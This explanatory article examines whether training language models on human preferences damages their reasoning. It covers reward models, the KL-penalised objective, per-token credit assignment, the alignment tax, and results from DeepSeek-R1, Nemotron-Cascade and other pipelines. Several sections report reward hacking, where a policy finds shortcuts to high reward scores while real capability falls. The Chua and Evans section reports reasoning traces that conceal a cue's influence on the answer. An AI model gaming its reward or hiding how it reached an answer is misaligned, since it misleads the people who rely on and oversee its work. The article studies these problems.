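# Does training on human preferences damage a language model's reasoning, truthfulness and planning?

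## How does a human preference become a change in a model's reasoning?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, a sampler picks one, and the cycle repeats. Developers who want an assistant train the model further, and much of that training uses comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more probable. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Preference training is the broader term for any training that pushes a model towards outputs that win such comparisons.

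Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Preference training affects that reasoning too, and some critics argue that rewarding answers people like leaves it cut short, invented or fragile. Judging this claim requires some technical background, because "reward" covers several different signals, and much of the evidence people cite concerns rewards for correct answers, which don't involve human preferences.

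### From text predictor to reward model

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Lambert (2026) illustrates this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has been trained further, gives Bush's name and his dates in office and stops.

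Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People write example answers, and the model trains to predict them token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern for much of what followed. The project employed about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage.

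The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Every pair in a ranking counted as one comparison, so nine answers gave 36. The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The company put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

A comparison shows only that the chosen answer was better than the alternatives on the screen, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, and every answer on the screen may be wrong. Some interfaces let people rate how much better an answer is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training. The comparisons also carry known biases, including a preference for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. Many teams now use another model's judgements in place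 of people's.

The comparisons go into fitting a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score does not change the probabilities. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models of this kind predicted the choices of the people who had supplied their data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. But a single score does not record why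 people preferred an answer, so points for sound reasoning look the same as points for a confident tone or a tidy list.

### The objective and its optimum

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers and the reward model scores them. The policy does not simply chase the score. Its objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The prompt is x, the response is y, π is the policy, and π_ref is a reference model, usually the model produced by SFT. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard reasons for the penalty. The reward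 model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring response becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 148 times as likely at β = 0.2. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the solution as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On that reading, preference training reweights responses the model could already write.

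Rafailov and colleagues solved the same equation for the reward. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for a response, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) substitutes this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy directly to the comparisons, so it targets the same optimum without a separate reward model.

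The formula describes classic RLHF better than it describes the training of today's reasoning models. Lambert says in *Lecture 5* that developers who train on automatically checked mathematics usually remove the penalty by setting β to zero, but that it is coming back for long tasks with tools.

### One advantage for every token

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes to work through a problem before giving its final answer. Lambert uses the example of adding the primes below 20. An ordinary model lists the eight primes and gives 77. A reasoning model first writes a passage between two markers, where it tests each number in turn and keeps a running total. It then states 77. On harder problems, the passage can run to thousands of tokens.

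For the training algorithm there is no wall between the passage and the answer. Both belong to one sequence y, drawn token by token from the same policy, and the logarithm of the sequence's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic update:

change in weights ∝ (R(x, y) − b(x)) · Σ_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Each term in the sum is the direction to move the weights to make token t more likely. The sum is multiplied by the advantage, which is the reward R minus a baseline b, such as the average reward for that prompt. The update pushes the probability of every token in the response up if the advantage is positive and down if it is negative.

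*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four answers score 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255.

| Sample | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage on every token |
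|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

Say that the trace in sample 1 counts 9 as a prime, carries on for several lines, strikes the 9 out again and finishes on a clear 77. The lines that treat 9 as a prime carry +1.57, exactly like the correct ones. Sample 4 may have opened with a flawless list and slipped in the last addition, and its flawless list carries −1.18. (The multiplier is the same; how far a token's probability moves also depends on how likely the token was to begin with.)

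Some of this averages out over many samples. A wrong turn that usually lowers the score will appear more often in below-average samples, so training will push against it more than for it. A wrong turn that doesn't affect the score gets no such correction. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved under mild assumptions that when samples share an identical opening, its tokens in effect receive the average reward of those samples. If samples 1 and 4 opened with the same sentence, that sentence would receive the advantage for their average score of 0.55, or about +0.20. They also found that shared openings are common in real training.

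The effect ends at the first token where the samples differ, though, and many mistakes come later than that. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), another model located the first error in failed mathematical traces, and more than 60% of those errors came after the 50th step. Samples are unlikely to match word for word for that long. *InT* used a right-or-wrong reward rather than human preferences, so coarse credit comes with reinforcement learning in general, and preference training inherits it.

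Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older algorithm behind InstructGPT, partly addresses the problem of assigning credit to individual tokens. It uses a second network, the value function, to predict the final reward from the text so far, which gives each token its own baseline. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, explain that this prediction is hard for long traces because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the credit problem, reports that responses in the early RLHF work ran to about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on a set of competition problems. Zhang calls giving every token the same advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter texts.

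### Where the reward comes from and how much it covers

A preference reward is a prediction of what people would choose. It suits a request such as Lambert's "Explain opportunity cost in economics", where clarity and completeness are matters of judgement. A verifiable reward depends on whether the output is correct. It is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer, such as 77, or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The same algorithms work with either reward.

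A process reward is given to individual steps of the trace. It may come from a person's judgement of the step, a model that imitates such judgements, or an estimate of how often the step leads to a right answer. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* tested, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones, so a bad step can receive different credit from the good step before it. This did better than a single final reward on two benchmarks. Process reward models have still spread slowly, which Sullivan and Koller say is because labelling every step is expensive and the policy can easily exploit such models to get undeserved reward.

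Rewards also differ in how much of the response they cover. Trace scoring gives the grader both the reasoning trace and the final answer, while answer-only scoring gives it only the answer. Answer-only scoring still trains the trace, because the update still sums over the trace's tokens and weights them by the answer's advantage.

What hiding does change shows up in the optimum. Write a response as a trace z followed by an answer a. If the reward depends on a alone, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for every trace that ends in a, and it cancels:

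π*(z|a, x) = π_ref(z|a, x)

Answer-only scoring therefore changes how often the policy reaches each answer, but not the mix of traces that lead to it. A bad trace that ends in a popular answer keeps its share of the traces leading to that answer. Under trace scoring, the cancellation fails, and a trace that the grader scores higher gains on one it scores lower, even when both end in the same answer. These results hold exactly only at the optimum. A real training run uses a limited number of samples, with noise from uniform credit, and is not guaranteed to reach the optimum.

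Reasoning models now mix these signals. Lambert describes the clean division between preference and verifiable rewards as a teaching device that practice rarely respects. *DeepSeek-R1* is a well-documented case, and the reward in its second stage of reinforcement learning is a sum:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

The reasoning reward is verifiable and covers mathematics, code and logic. The general reward comes mainly from reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the language reward favours reasoning traces that stay in one language. DeepSeek scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to limit interference with the reasoning, but scored the whole response, including the trace, for harmlessness.

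The preferences in this sum were a small part of the training and came from a model, not directly from people. DeepSeek's previous model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each pair of answers for the helpfulness model four times, with the order assigned at random, and the company kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. Preference rewards were used only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds shortcuts to a high score. The prompts behind the helpfulness model were all non-reasoning questions, so a preference between two pieces of creative writing could affect the trained model's mathematics only through the weights that both tasks share.

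## Why might rewarding reasoning make it worse?

People who work on hard problems try things that fail, change their minds and entertain ideas that sound odd. A reasoning trace that does the same makes unattractive reading. If training rewards text that people find attractive, it ought to strip those parts out, and the model may need them. As a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. Preference training gives one score to a whole response, and that score drives the update for every token, including the reasoning.
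2. The score predicts what raters will like, and raters like answers that look good, whether or not they are right.
3. Dead ends, doubt and unusual hypotheses look bad.
4. Dead ends, doubt and unusual hypotheses help a model solve hard problems.
5. Training therefore makes them rarer, and the model gets worse at hard problems.

Premise 1 is true of GRPO by design and partly true of PPO. Premise 2 is partly true, since raters can often, but not always, tell a right answer from a wrong one. DeepSeek-R1 offers some support for premise 4. Chua and Evans (2025) point out in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1's rewards came mostly from checks of the final answer, and that it learned under them to express uncertainty, back out of mistakes and discuss different strategies. Habits that spread under a reward for correct answers probably help to produce correct answers,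 though some could be by-products.

### Early statements

An early version of the argument appeared in October 2023 in *AI #33: Cool New Interpretability Paper*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter. Mowshowitz was commenting on posts by someone called Lumpen about a language model that played chess at a rating of about 1800, the level of a strong club player. It was built on the same underlying model as ChatGPT, but its developers had tuned it to follow instructions without RLHF. ChatGPT played badly, so Lumpen concluded that RLHF damages reasoning.

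Mowshowitz argued that when developers use RLHF to stop a model giving damaging answers to certain questions, they "necessarily reinforce against accurate maps and logical consistency" in general, unless they do something highly bespoke to prevent it. One reader objected to "necessarily", arguing that RLHF is a crude algorithm that reinforces whatever happens to get credit. Even if discouraging damaging answers must harm reasoning somewhat, the reader said, RLHF probably does far more harm than it has to, and later methods could do less.

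The newsletter also has an example of how this kind of inference can go wrong. In March 2023 Lumpen blamed RLHF for the weakness of Bard, then Google's chatbot, but by October Mowshowitz thought the main cause was that Google had shipped a tiny model.

The other common citation is *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), in which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check". He asked readers to imagine training AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, by showing people pairs of board positions and asking which they liked better. The program would learn to reach positions that people like, which is a poor substitute for winning. It would also find strange positions that the reward model scored highly by accident. Karpathy said that chat models trained this way for too long also find responses that score highly by accident, and may start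 answering many prompts with "The the the the the the".

Yet in the same post, Karpathy called RLHF a "net helpful" step and did not claim that it damages reasoning. His favourite reason for thinking it helps was that people find it much easier to pick the best of several poems than to write a good one, so comparisons draw out knowledge that written examples can't. He also thought a strong enough reward model could teach a model not to make things up.

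His later complaint is closer to premise 1. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that reinforcement learning makes every token of a successful attempt more likely, including those in mistaken steps, and compared this to "sucking supervision through a straw". But his example was a mathematics problem with a known answer, so the reward was verifiable and didn't depend on human preferences.

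### Does the conclusion follow?

Premise 3 holds only if the grader can see the reasoning trace. A grader that reads only the final answer can't penalize a dead end in the trace, and if dead ends lead to better answers, training makes them more likely.

A made-up case shows how much depends on this. Suppose half of a model's traces contain a dead end, that these traces reach the right answer 80% of the time, and that the tidy ones reach it 50% of the time. With β at 1, the optimum of the training objective looks like this under four scoring rules:

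| Scoring rule | Traces with a dead end | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 65% |
| +1 for a right answer | 56% | 83% |
| +1 for a right answer, −1 for a dead end | 32% | 79% |
| −1 for a dead end, nothing for a right answer | 27% | 58% |

With answer-only scoring, dead ends become more common. A penalty of about a quarter of a point would cancel their advantage, so the grader need not dislike them strongly. Even with a full-point penalty, the model ends up better than it was before training, because the score also rewards right answers, but it misses four points it could have gained. The model ends up worse than it started only in the last row.

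So the argument also has to assume that the score is a poor guide to correctness. That assumption is most plausible for problems whose answers raters can't check, and least plausible for school arithmetic.

### Three routes to the reasoning

Preference training could change a model's reasoning by scoring the reasoning directly, by scoring only the answer but also adjusting the reasoning that led to it, or by training on other tasks that use the same weights. The predictions below are deduced from how training works, not from experiments.

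Older chat models wrote any reasoning as part of the visible answer, so graders usually scored the reasoning too, which is called direct scoring or trace scoring. If direct scoring makes reasoning worse, dead ends should become rarer even among traces that reach the same answer, and hiding the trace from the grader should stop the decline.

When the grader sees only the answer, dead ends that help the model reach a better answer should become more common. The relative frequency of different reasoning traces that lead to the same answer should barely change, because the grader can't tell them apart. But if raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, training will favour whatever reasoning leads to confident wrong answers. Better judgements of the answers can fix this problem, which remains even when the reasoning is hidden from raters.

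Training on prompts that involve no reasoning can still change how a model reasons, because the model uses the same weights for both kinds of prompt. A model that learns to give short, assured replies to everyday questions may begin to write short, assured reasoning about mathematics. Hiding the trace does not prevent this either. The size of the effect should depend on what the preference data contain and how far the KL penalty lets the model drift. The effect could also be good, since practice at clear explanation might make traces clearer. Mowshowitz's mechanism, in which learning to evade sensitive questions leads to worse logic elsewhere, fits this route best.

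One training run can use all of these routes. DeepSeek-R1's did, with one preference reward that excluded the reasoning trace and another that included it.

### Can a reward model judge reasoning?

The harm from direct scoring depends on how bad the grader's judgement is, and researchers have tested graders separately from training. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs to four reward models that score solutions to mathematics problems. They deleted the question, swapped in a different one, changed its numbers, or cut some or all of the steps from the solution. Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, while cutting every step and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

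They then used the reward models to choose among answers. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The figures are average accuracy, in per cent, over four sets of problems:

| What the reward model read | Llama 3.2 1B, best of 8 | Qwen2.5-Math 7B, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 24.8 | 64.4 |
| Question and full solution | 35.2 | 67.4 |
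| Full solution, no question | 32.2 | 67.2 |
| Question and second half of solution | 32.2 | 66.4 |
| Question and first half of solution | 32.6 | 64.5 |
| Full solution, wrong question | 24.0 | 64.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it follows from the question. The claim about consistency is well supported, since the reward model for Llama still added 7.4 points without the question, compared with 10.4 with it. But the claim that reward models don't check the solution against the question is too strong. A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so deleting the question removes less information than it seems to. Substituting the wrong question eliminated the benefit, so the reward models do use the question when they have one. For Llama, removing the question also reduced the benefit as much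 as removing the first half of the solution.

These reward models had also learned from labels of right and wrong, not from human preferences. Training on preferences puts less pressure on a reward model to check the logic, so a model trained that way may well do worse, but this experiment can't show that. It also didn't test whether a dead end lowers the score of a good solution.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that many reward models become unreliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning differs from their training data. This weakness bears more directly on unusual hypotheses, but an unreliable score can be too high or too low, so an odd idea might gain as easily as lose. Liu and colleagues also report that reward models which write a critique before scoring tend to judge better when the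 underlying model reasons better, especially in mathematics and code. If so, this part of the argument should weaken as models improve. But they warn that a reward model's accuracy on a test set may not carry over to training.

Chua and Evans came closest to testing premise 3. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with an added cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and kept the cases where the cue changed the model's answer. They sampled each case ten times, looking for two responses with the same final answer, only one of which admitted the cue's influence. They then had GPT-4o rate each response separately from 0 to 10, telling it to give higher ratings to responses that follow the user's instructions.

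One example question is which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders. The first response says that the Mississippian culture seems to fit best, but defers to the professor and answers Hohokam. The second simply asserts that the Hohokam were the mound builders. GPT-4o gave the first response 0 and the second 9. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o scored the response that hid the cue higher in 63% of pairs from Google's Gemini model and 71% of pairs from Qwen's. Checking only the final answer would have given both responses in each pair the same score.

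This is decent evidence that a grader can prefer reasoning that conceals how the model reached its answer. It is weaker evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4o stood in for the companies' own reward models, which were not available. The response that admits using the cue also tends to argue for one answer and give another, and a careful human might mark it down for that. Length may matter too. Chua and Evans found that the response that hid the cue was the shorter one in 69% of pairs for Gemini, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen. Preference data often favour longer answers, so a reward model trained on them could prefer the response that admits using the cue.

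### What counts as evidence

Tests of graders show which behavior a reward would encourage, but not whether training changed the model's behavior. The KL penalty may keep the model close to its starting point, or training may stop before the behavior changes.

The best way to test whether preference training changed a model's reasoning is to compare a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before that training with one from just after. Both have the same base model and earlier training, so any difference comes from the preference stage. Repeating that stage from the same starting point with the reasoning trace hidden from the grader would show how much of the difference depends on the grader scoring the trace directly.

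Comparing two released models gives much weaker evidence. In the professor test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue in 59% of the answers it had changed, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Chua and Evans suggest that reward models may help explain such gaps, but the two models' later training differs in many ways, even though they share a base. In the same paper, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces written by R1 acknowledged the cue 48% of the time, while Meta's own instruction-tuned version almost never did. Imitating different examples was enough to produce a large gap, without a new round of reinforcement learning. The chess comparison has the same problem, because two models built on one base can differ in the example answers they were trained on as well as in RLHF.

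Training with verifiable rewards and training on human preferences both give one score to thousands of tokens, so experiments with verifiable rewards can help show the effects of scoring this way. They can't show what human raters dislike. If rewarding correct mathematics makes reasoning traces worse, human taste can't be the cause, but if it makes them better, rewarding pleasing answers could still do harm.

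## Does preference training lower a model's capability?

Developers noticed early on that RLHF could weaken some of a model's skills. They called this an alignment tax, meaning the capability a model loses when it learns to behave as people want. When tested before and after training, some models got worse, some got better, and several got better on some tests and worse on others.

### The alignment tax

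The OpenAI team behind InstructGPT reported the best-known case in 2022. After RLHF the model did worse than GPT-3, the base model it came from, on several public tests. SQuAD and DROP ask questions about a passage, HellaSwag asks for the likeliest continuation of a short scene, and a fourth test asks for translations from French. The team's remedy was to keep some ordinary text prediction in the training:

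maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + γ · E[log π(text)]

The last average covers passages from the pretraining data, and γ sets its weight. Each update then trains the model both to give answers that score well and to predict ordinary text. This reversed much of the drop in performance, and labelers liked the answers just as much. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on the other three tests. Raising the KL penalty instead worked less well.

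Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that whether RLHF lowered capability depended on the model's size. Their small models scored worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Their models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) scored better when the prompt held only the question, and about the same as before when it also held worked examples. This is probably because RLHF taught the large models to answer a question instead of continuing the text, and worked examples already get a base model to answer. If so, RLHF made the large models' existing abilities easier to use and added few new ones.

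Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked the loss of capability during training. They tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on chat transcripts and then used a simple form of preference training. In each round, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model trained on those picks. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined, so a developer who stopped early could have reported a gain on that test.

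SQuAD and DROP are not very good tests of reasoning. They score an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so a model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose marks for a correct answer. Some of the early drop in scores after preference training may have come from this change in style.

Lin and colleagues also compared remedies, including early stopping, penalties for changing the weights, and training only a small set of added weights. All of them reduced the tax, and all of them gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

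θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Averaging moves each weight a fraction α of the way from its old value to its new one, so a developer can try several values of α without further training. Replaying pretraining text, which resembles OpenAI's remedy, did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues suspect that the replayed text covered too little, since it was only about 0.01% of the original pretraining data. They improved the trade-off further by choosing a different α for each group of layers.

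Some of the tax has nothing to do with what people like. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, blame a flaw in the loss function for DPO's trouble with mathematics. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer, lowers that of the other, and eases off as the gap between them widens. The strength of the push on a pair is proportional to

σ(−β · gap)

where the gap is how far the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has moved from its value under the reference model. The push starts at 0.5. Two essays differ in hundreds of tokens, so the gap can grow large and the push can fade. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in one token. Suppose that both versions of that token start out equally likely and that training takes the right one to 80% and the wrong one to 5%. The gap is ln 16, or about 2.8, and at a typical β of 0.1 the push has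 dropped only to 0.43.

Training therefore keeps lowering the wrong token's probability without slowing down. The gradient on a token's raw score is proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so it shrinks toward zero when training raises the probability and grows when training lowers it. This would happen even if every label in the dataset were correct. Mao and colleagues argue that this is how models collapse on mathematical data, and they designed a loss whose gradient is largest at the start and shrinks whichever way the probability moves. On three models with seven to nine billion parameters, their loss reduced scores on four reasoning benchmarks less than DPO did, though it still reduced them.

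### When the score and the quality part ways

Lin and colleagues' model lost skills while its reward kept rising. Over-optimisation is closely related: the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to predict falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate every checkpoint would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the large one, trained a policy against one of the smaller models, and then scored the policy's answers with the large model, treating its scores as the true quality.

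For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed a simple curve:

true reward = d(a − b · ln d), where d = √KL

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, a describes how fast the early training helps, and b describes how fast the errors catch up. The slope of the curve is a − b − b · ln d. It reaches zero when ln d = a/b − 1, so the true reward peaks at

d = exp(a/b − 1)

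and falls from there on, even though the small reward model may go on reporting progress. At the peak the true reward is b · exp(a/b − 1). By d = exp(a/b) the whole gain is gone, which takes about 2.7 times the distance, or 7.4 times the KL.

With made-up values of a = 3 and b = 1, the true reward peaks at 7.4 at a KL of about 55, and the gain is gone by a KL of about 400. If b is a tenth lower, the peak rises to 9.3 and moves to a KL of about 106. A slightly better reward model therefore allows much more training before the true reward starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that b did shrink as the reward model grew, while a single value of a fit every size. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the true reward available at a given KL.

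*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same curve in DPO, even though DPO fits no separate reward model. Quality rose and then fell, sometimes before the model had finished one pass through its data. But the curve describes how highly the stand-in for people would rate the answers. It doesn't predict performance in mathematics or code, which could peak sooner, later or not at all.

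### Losses in recent pipelines

*DeepSeek-R1* shows a capability falling during preference training. The score from the helpfulness reward model rises while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines. DeepSeek's engineers attribute this to reward hacking, so they used preference rewards for only 400 steps. The reward model was large, with the same architecture as R1 itself. The engineers had also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, which makes the usual bias towards long answers a less likely cause.

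The short dose did no visible harm. These are the scores from before and after the whole stage, in per cent apart from the Codeforces rating:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests, judged by a model) | 75.6 | 92.3 |

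The table can't show that the preference reward helped with code, because the first 1,300 steps did not use it and the verifiable rewards were used until the end. A larger gain earlier could easily have masked a small loss in the last 400 steps.

*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025) describes a Korean–English reasoning model from NAVER Cloud. The developers used the same order of training, running RLHF after training on verifiable rewards. They report "a slight degradation" in reasoning after RLHF but give no figure. Their reward model received only the final response, so it could not have penalized messy reasoning.

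The KL penalty is a more likely cause. It was fairly strong, at 0.1, and it held the model close to the SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint came before the training on verifiable rewards, so the penalty would have pulled the model back towards weaker reasoning. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by measuring the penalty from the checkpoint after that training instead.

NAVER's remedy was to mix prompts with verifiable rewards and prompts with preference rewards in every batch. The developers say that this kept the gains from both kinds of training. Mixing them makes sense whatever caused the problem, because the model now earns less reward as soon as its mathematics gets worse.

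They also point to Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 family of models, whose scores on competition mathematics and code fell over the last two stages of training. But one of those stages was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to switch between long reasoning and quick answers, and the other mixed preference scores with rule-based checks, so preference rewards can account for only part of the decline. Alibaba's team suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the specialised skills, and accepted the lower scores in exchange for a more general assistant.

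At Amazon, the choice of prompts made the difference. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe eight stages of training on an open base model with 106 billion parameters. RLHF comes last because its reward is the easiest to game, and the final position limits how long the model can exploit it. The reward came from an open reward model with eight billion parameters, and the team tried several public sets of prompts:

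- HH-RLHF, a set of short everyday conversations, "noticeably degraded" other abilities when the team used it whole, above all coding and instruction following.
- HelpSteer3, a more varied and demanding set, raised the reward only slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts about following complex instructions or using tools were unsuitable, because the reward model could not tell whether an answer met the requirements.

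The team then removed the HH-RLHF examples with empty, missing or broken answers, and trained on the remaining 76,000 or so of 112,000. But training used only the prompts, not the dataset's answers, so either the filter helped by removing bad prompts along with the bad answers, or something else changed between the runs. Chang and colleagues give no figures for how bad the failed runs were.

The final run did little damage. The win rate on the difficult half of Arena-Hard v2, a newer version of ArenaHard, rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on creative writing from 38.6% to 53.0%. AIME 2024 fell from 85.0% to 83.75%, and AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0%. Chang and colleagues say none of the benchmarks they monitored changed by more than 1.3 points. Their results also show that Seal-0, a set of hard web-search questions, fell from 54.0% to 51.4%, although these figures may come from separate evaluation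 runs.

### A pipeline that gained

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the chip company NVIDIA. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, put RLHF first, straight after SFT and before any training on verifiable rewards. They left out prompts about mathematics and competitive programming altogether. Scores on mathematics and code went up anyway:

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 14B before | 14B after |
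|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 34.5 | 38.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 71.3 |
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

The columns show results for reasoning models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. RLHF was the only change between the two measurements, so this comparison is much cleaner than DeepSeek's. Scores on programming problems rose by about ten points, even though the training contained no programming contests. That gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training always damages reasoning.

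The loss is even bigger on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit or a required format. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores to qualities that people like in an answer, and these can conflict with strict constraints. They also found that the RLHF prompts resembled those in the test, so the training directly affected the behaviour that IFEval measures. The same run improved several other skills.

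They attribute the gains to RLHF reducing repetition and rambling. Before RLHF, the small and medium-sized SFT models hit the 32,000-token limit before finishing on 15–20% of AIME attempts. RLHF capped responses at 12,000 tokens. The reward model normally received only the final answer, but if the model never finished thinking, the reward model received the whole unfinished response and usually gave it a low score. After training, the 8B model used far fewer reasoning tokens on programming problems and solved more of them at every level of difficulty. Shorter reasoning helped most on simple questions, where the model had been thinking for longer than necessary.

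The experiments don't show how much of the gain came from human preferences and how much came from a rule that amounts to "finish within 12,000 tokens". A run with the same cap and no reward model would have helped a great deal in separating the two.

The stage after RLHF rewarded models for obeying instructions that a program could check. For the 8B model, the reward also included a preference score, but only when the answer had obeyed every instruction. This stage raised the 8B model's IFEval score to 83.3%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 67.3% to 65.2% and its AIME 2025 score fell from 75.1% to 72.3%, losing most of what RLHF had gained on AIME 2025. The 14B model had no such loss on AIME. Later training on mathematics more than made up the difference, but the 8B model's results show that capability can fall even when the reward isn't based on preference alone.

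### What separates the cases?

| Pipeline | Position of preference training | Reward model | Effect on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | After verifiable rewards, then alongside them | Same architecture as the policy | Codeforces fell as the reward rose; no net loss over the stage with 400 steps |
| HyperCLOVA X THINK | After verifiable rewards | Fitted to ratings by experts and in-house models | Slight loss in reasoning, avoided by interleaving |
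| Rufus-Air | Last of eight stages | 8 billion parameters | Coding fell with unfiltered prompts; little change in the final run |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Before verifiable rewards | 72 billion parameters | Gains in both |

Training order may affect whether RLHF lowers a model's capability, but the evidence is inconclusive. RLHF could damage a specialised skill if it follows mathematics training, whereas straight after SFT it may mostly reduce rambling. NVIDIA's team initially trained on mathematics before RLHF, then reversed the order. They found that RLHF gave mathematics training a better starting point and reduced the number of steps it needed. But they don't report final scores for the two orders side by side, and Amazon ran RLHF last with hardly any loss.

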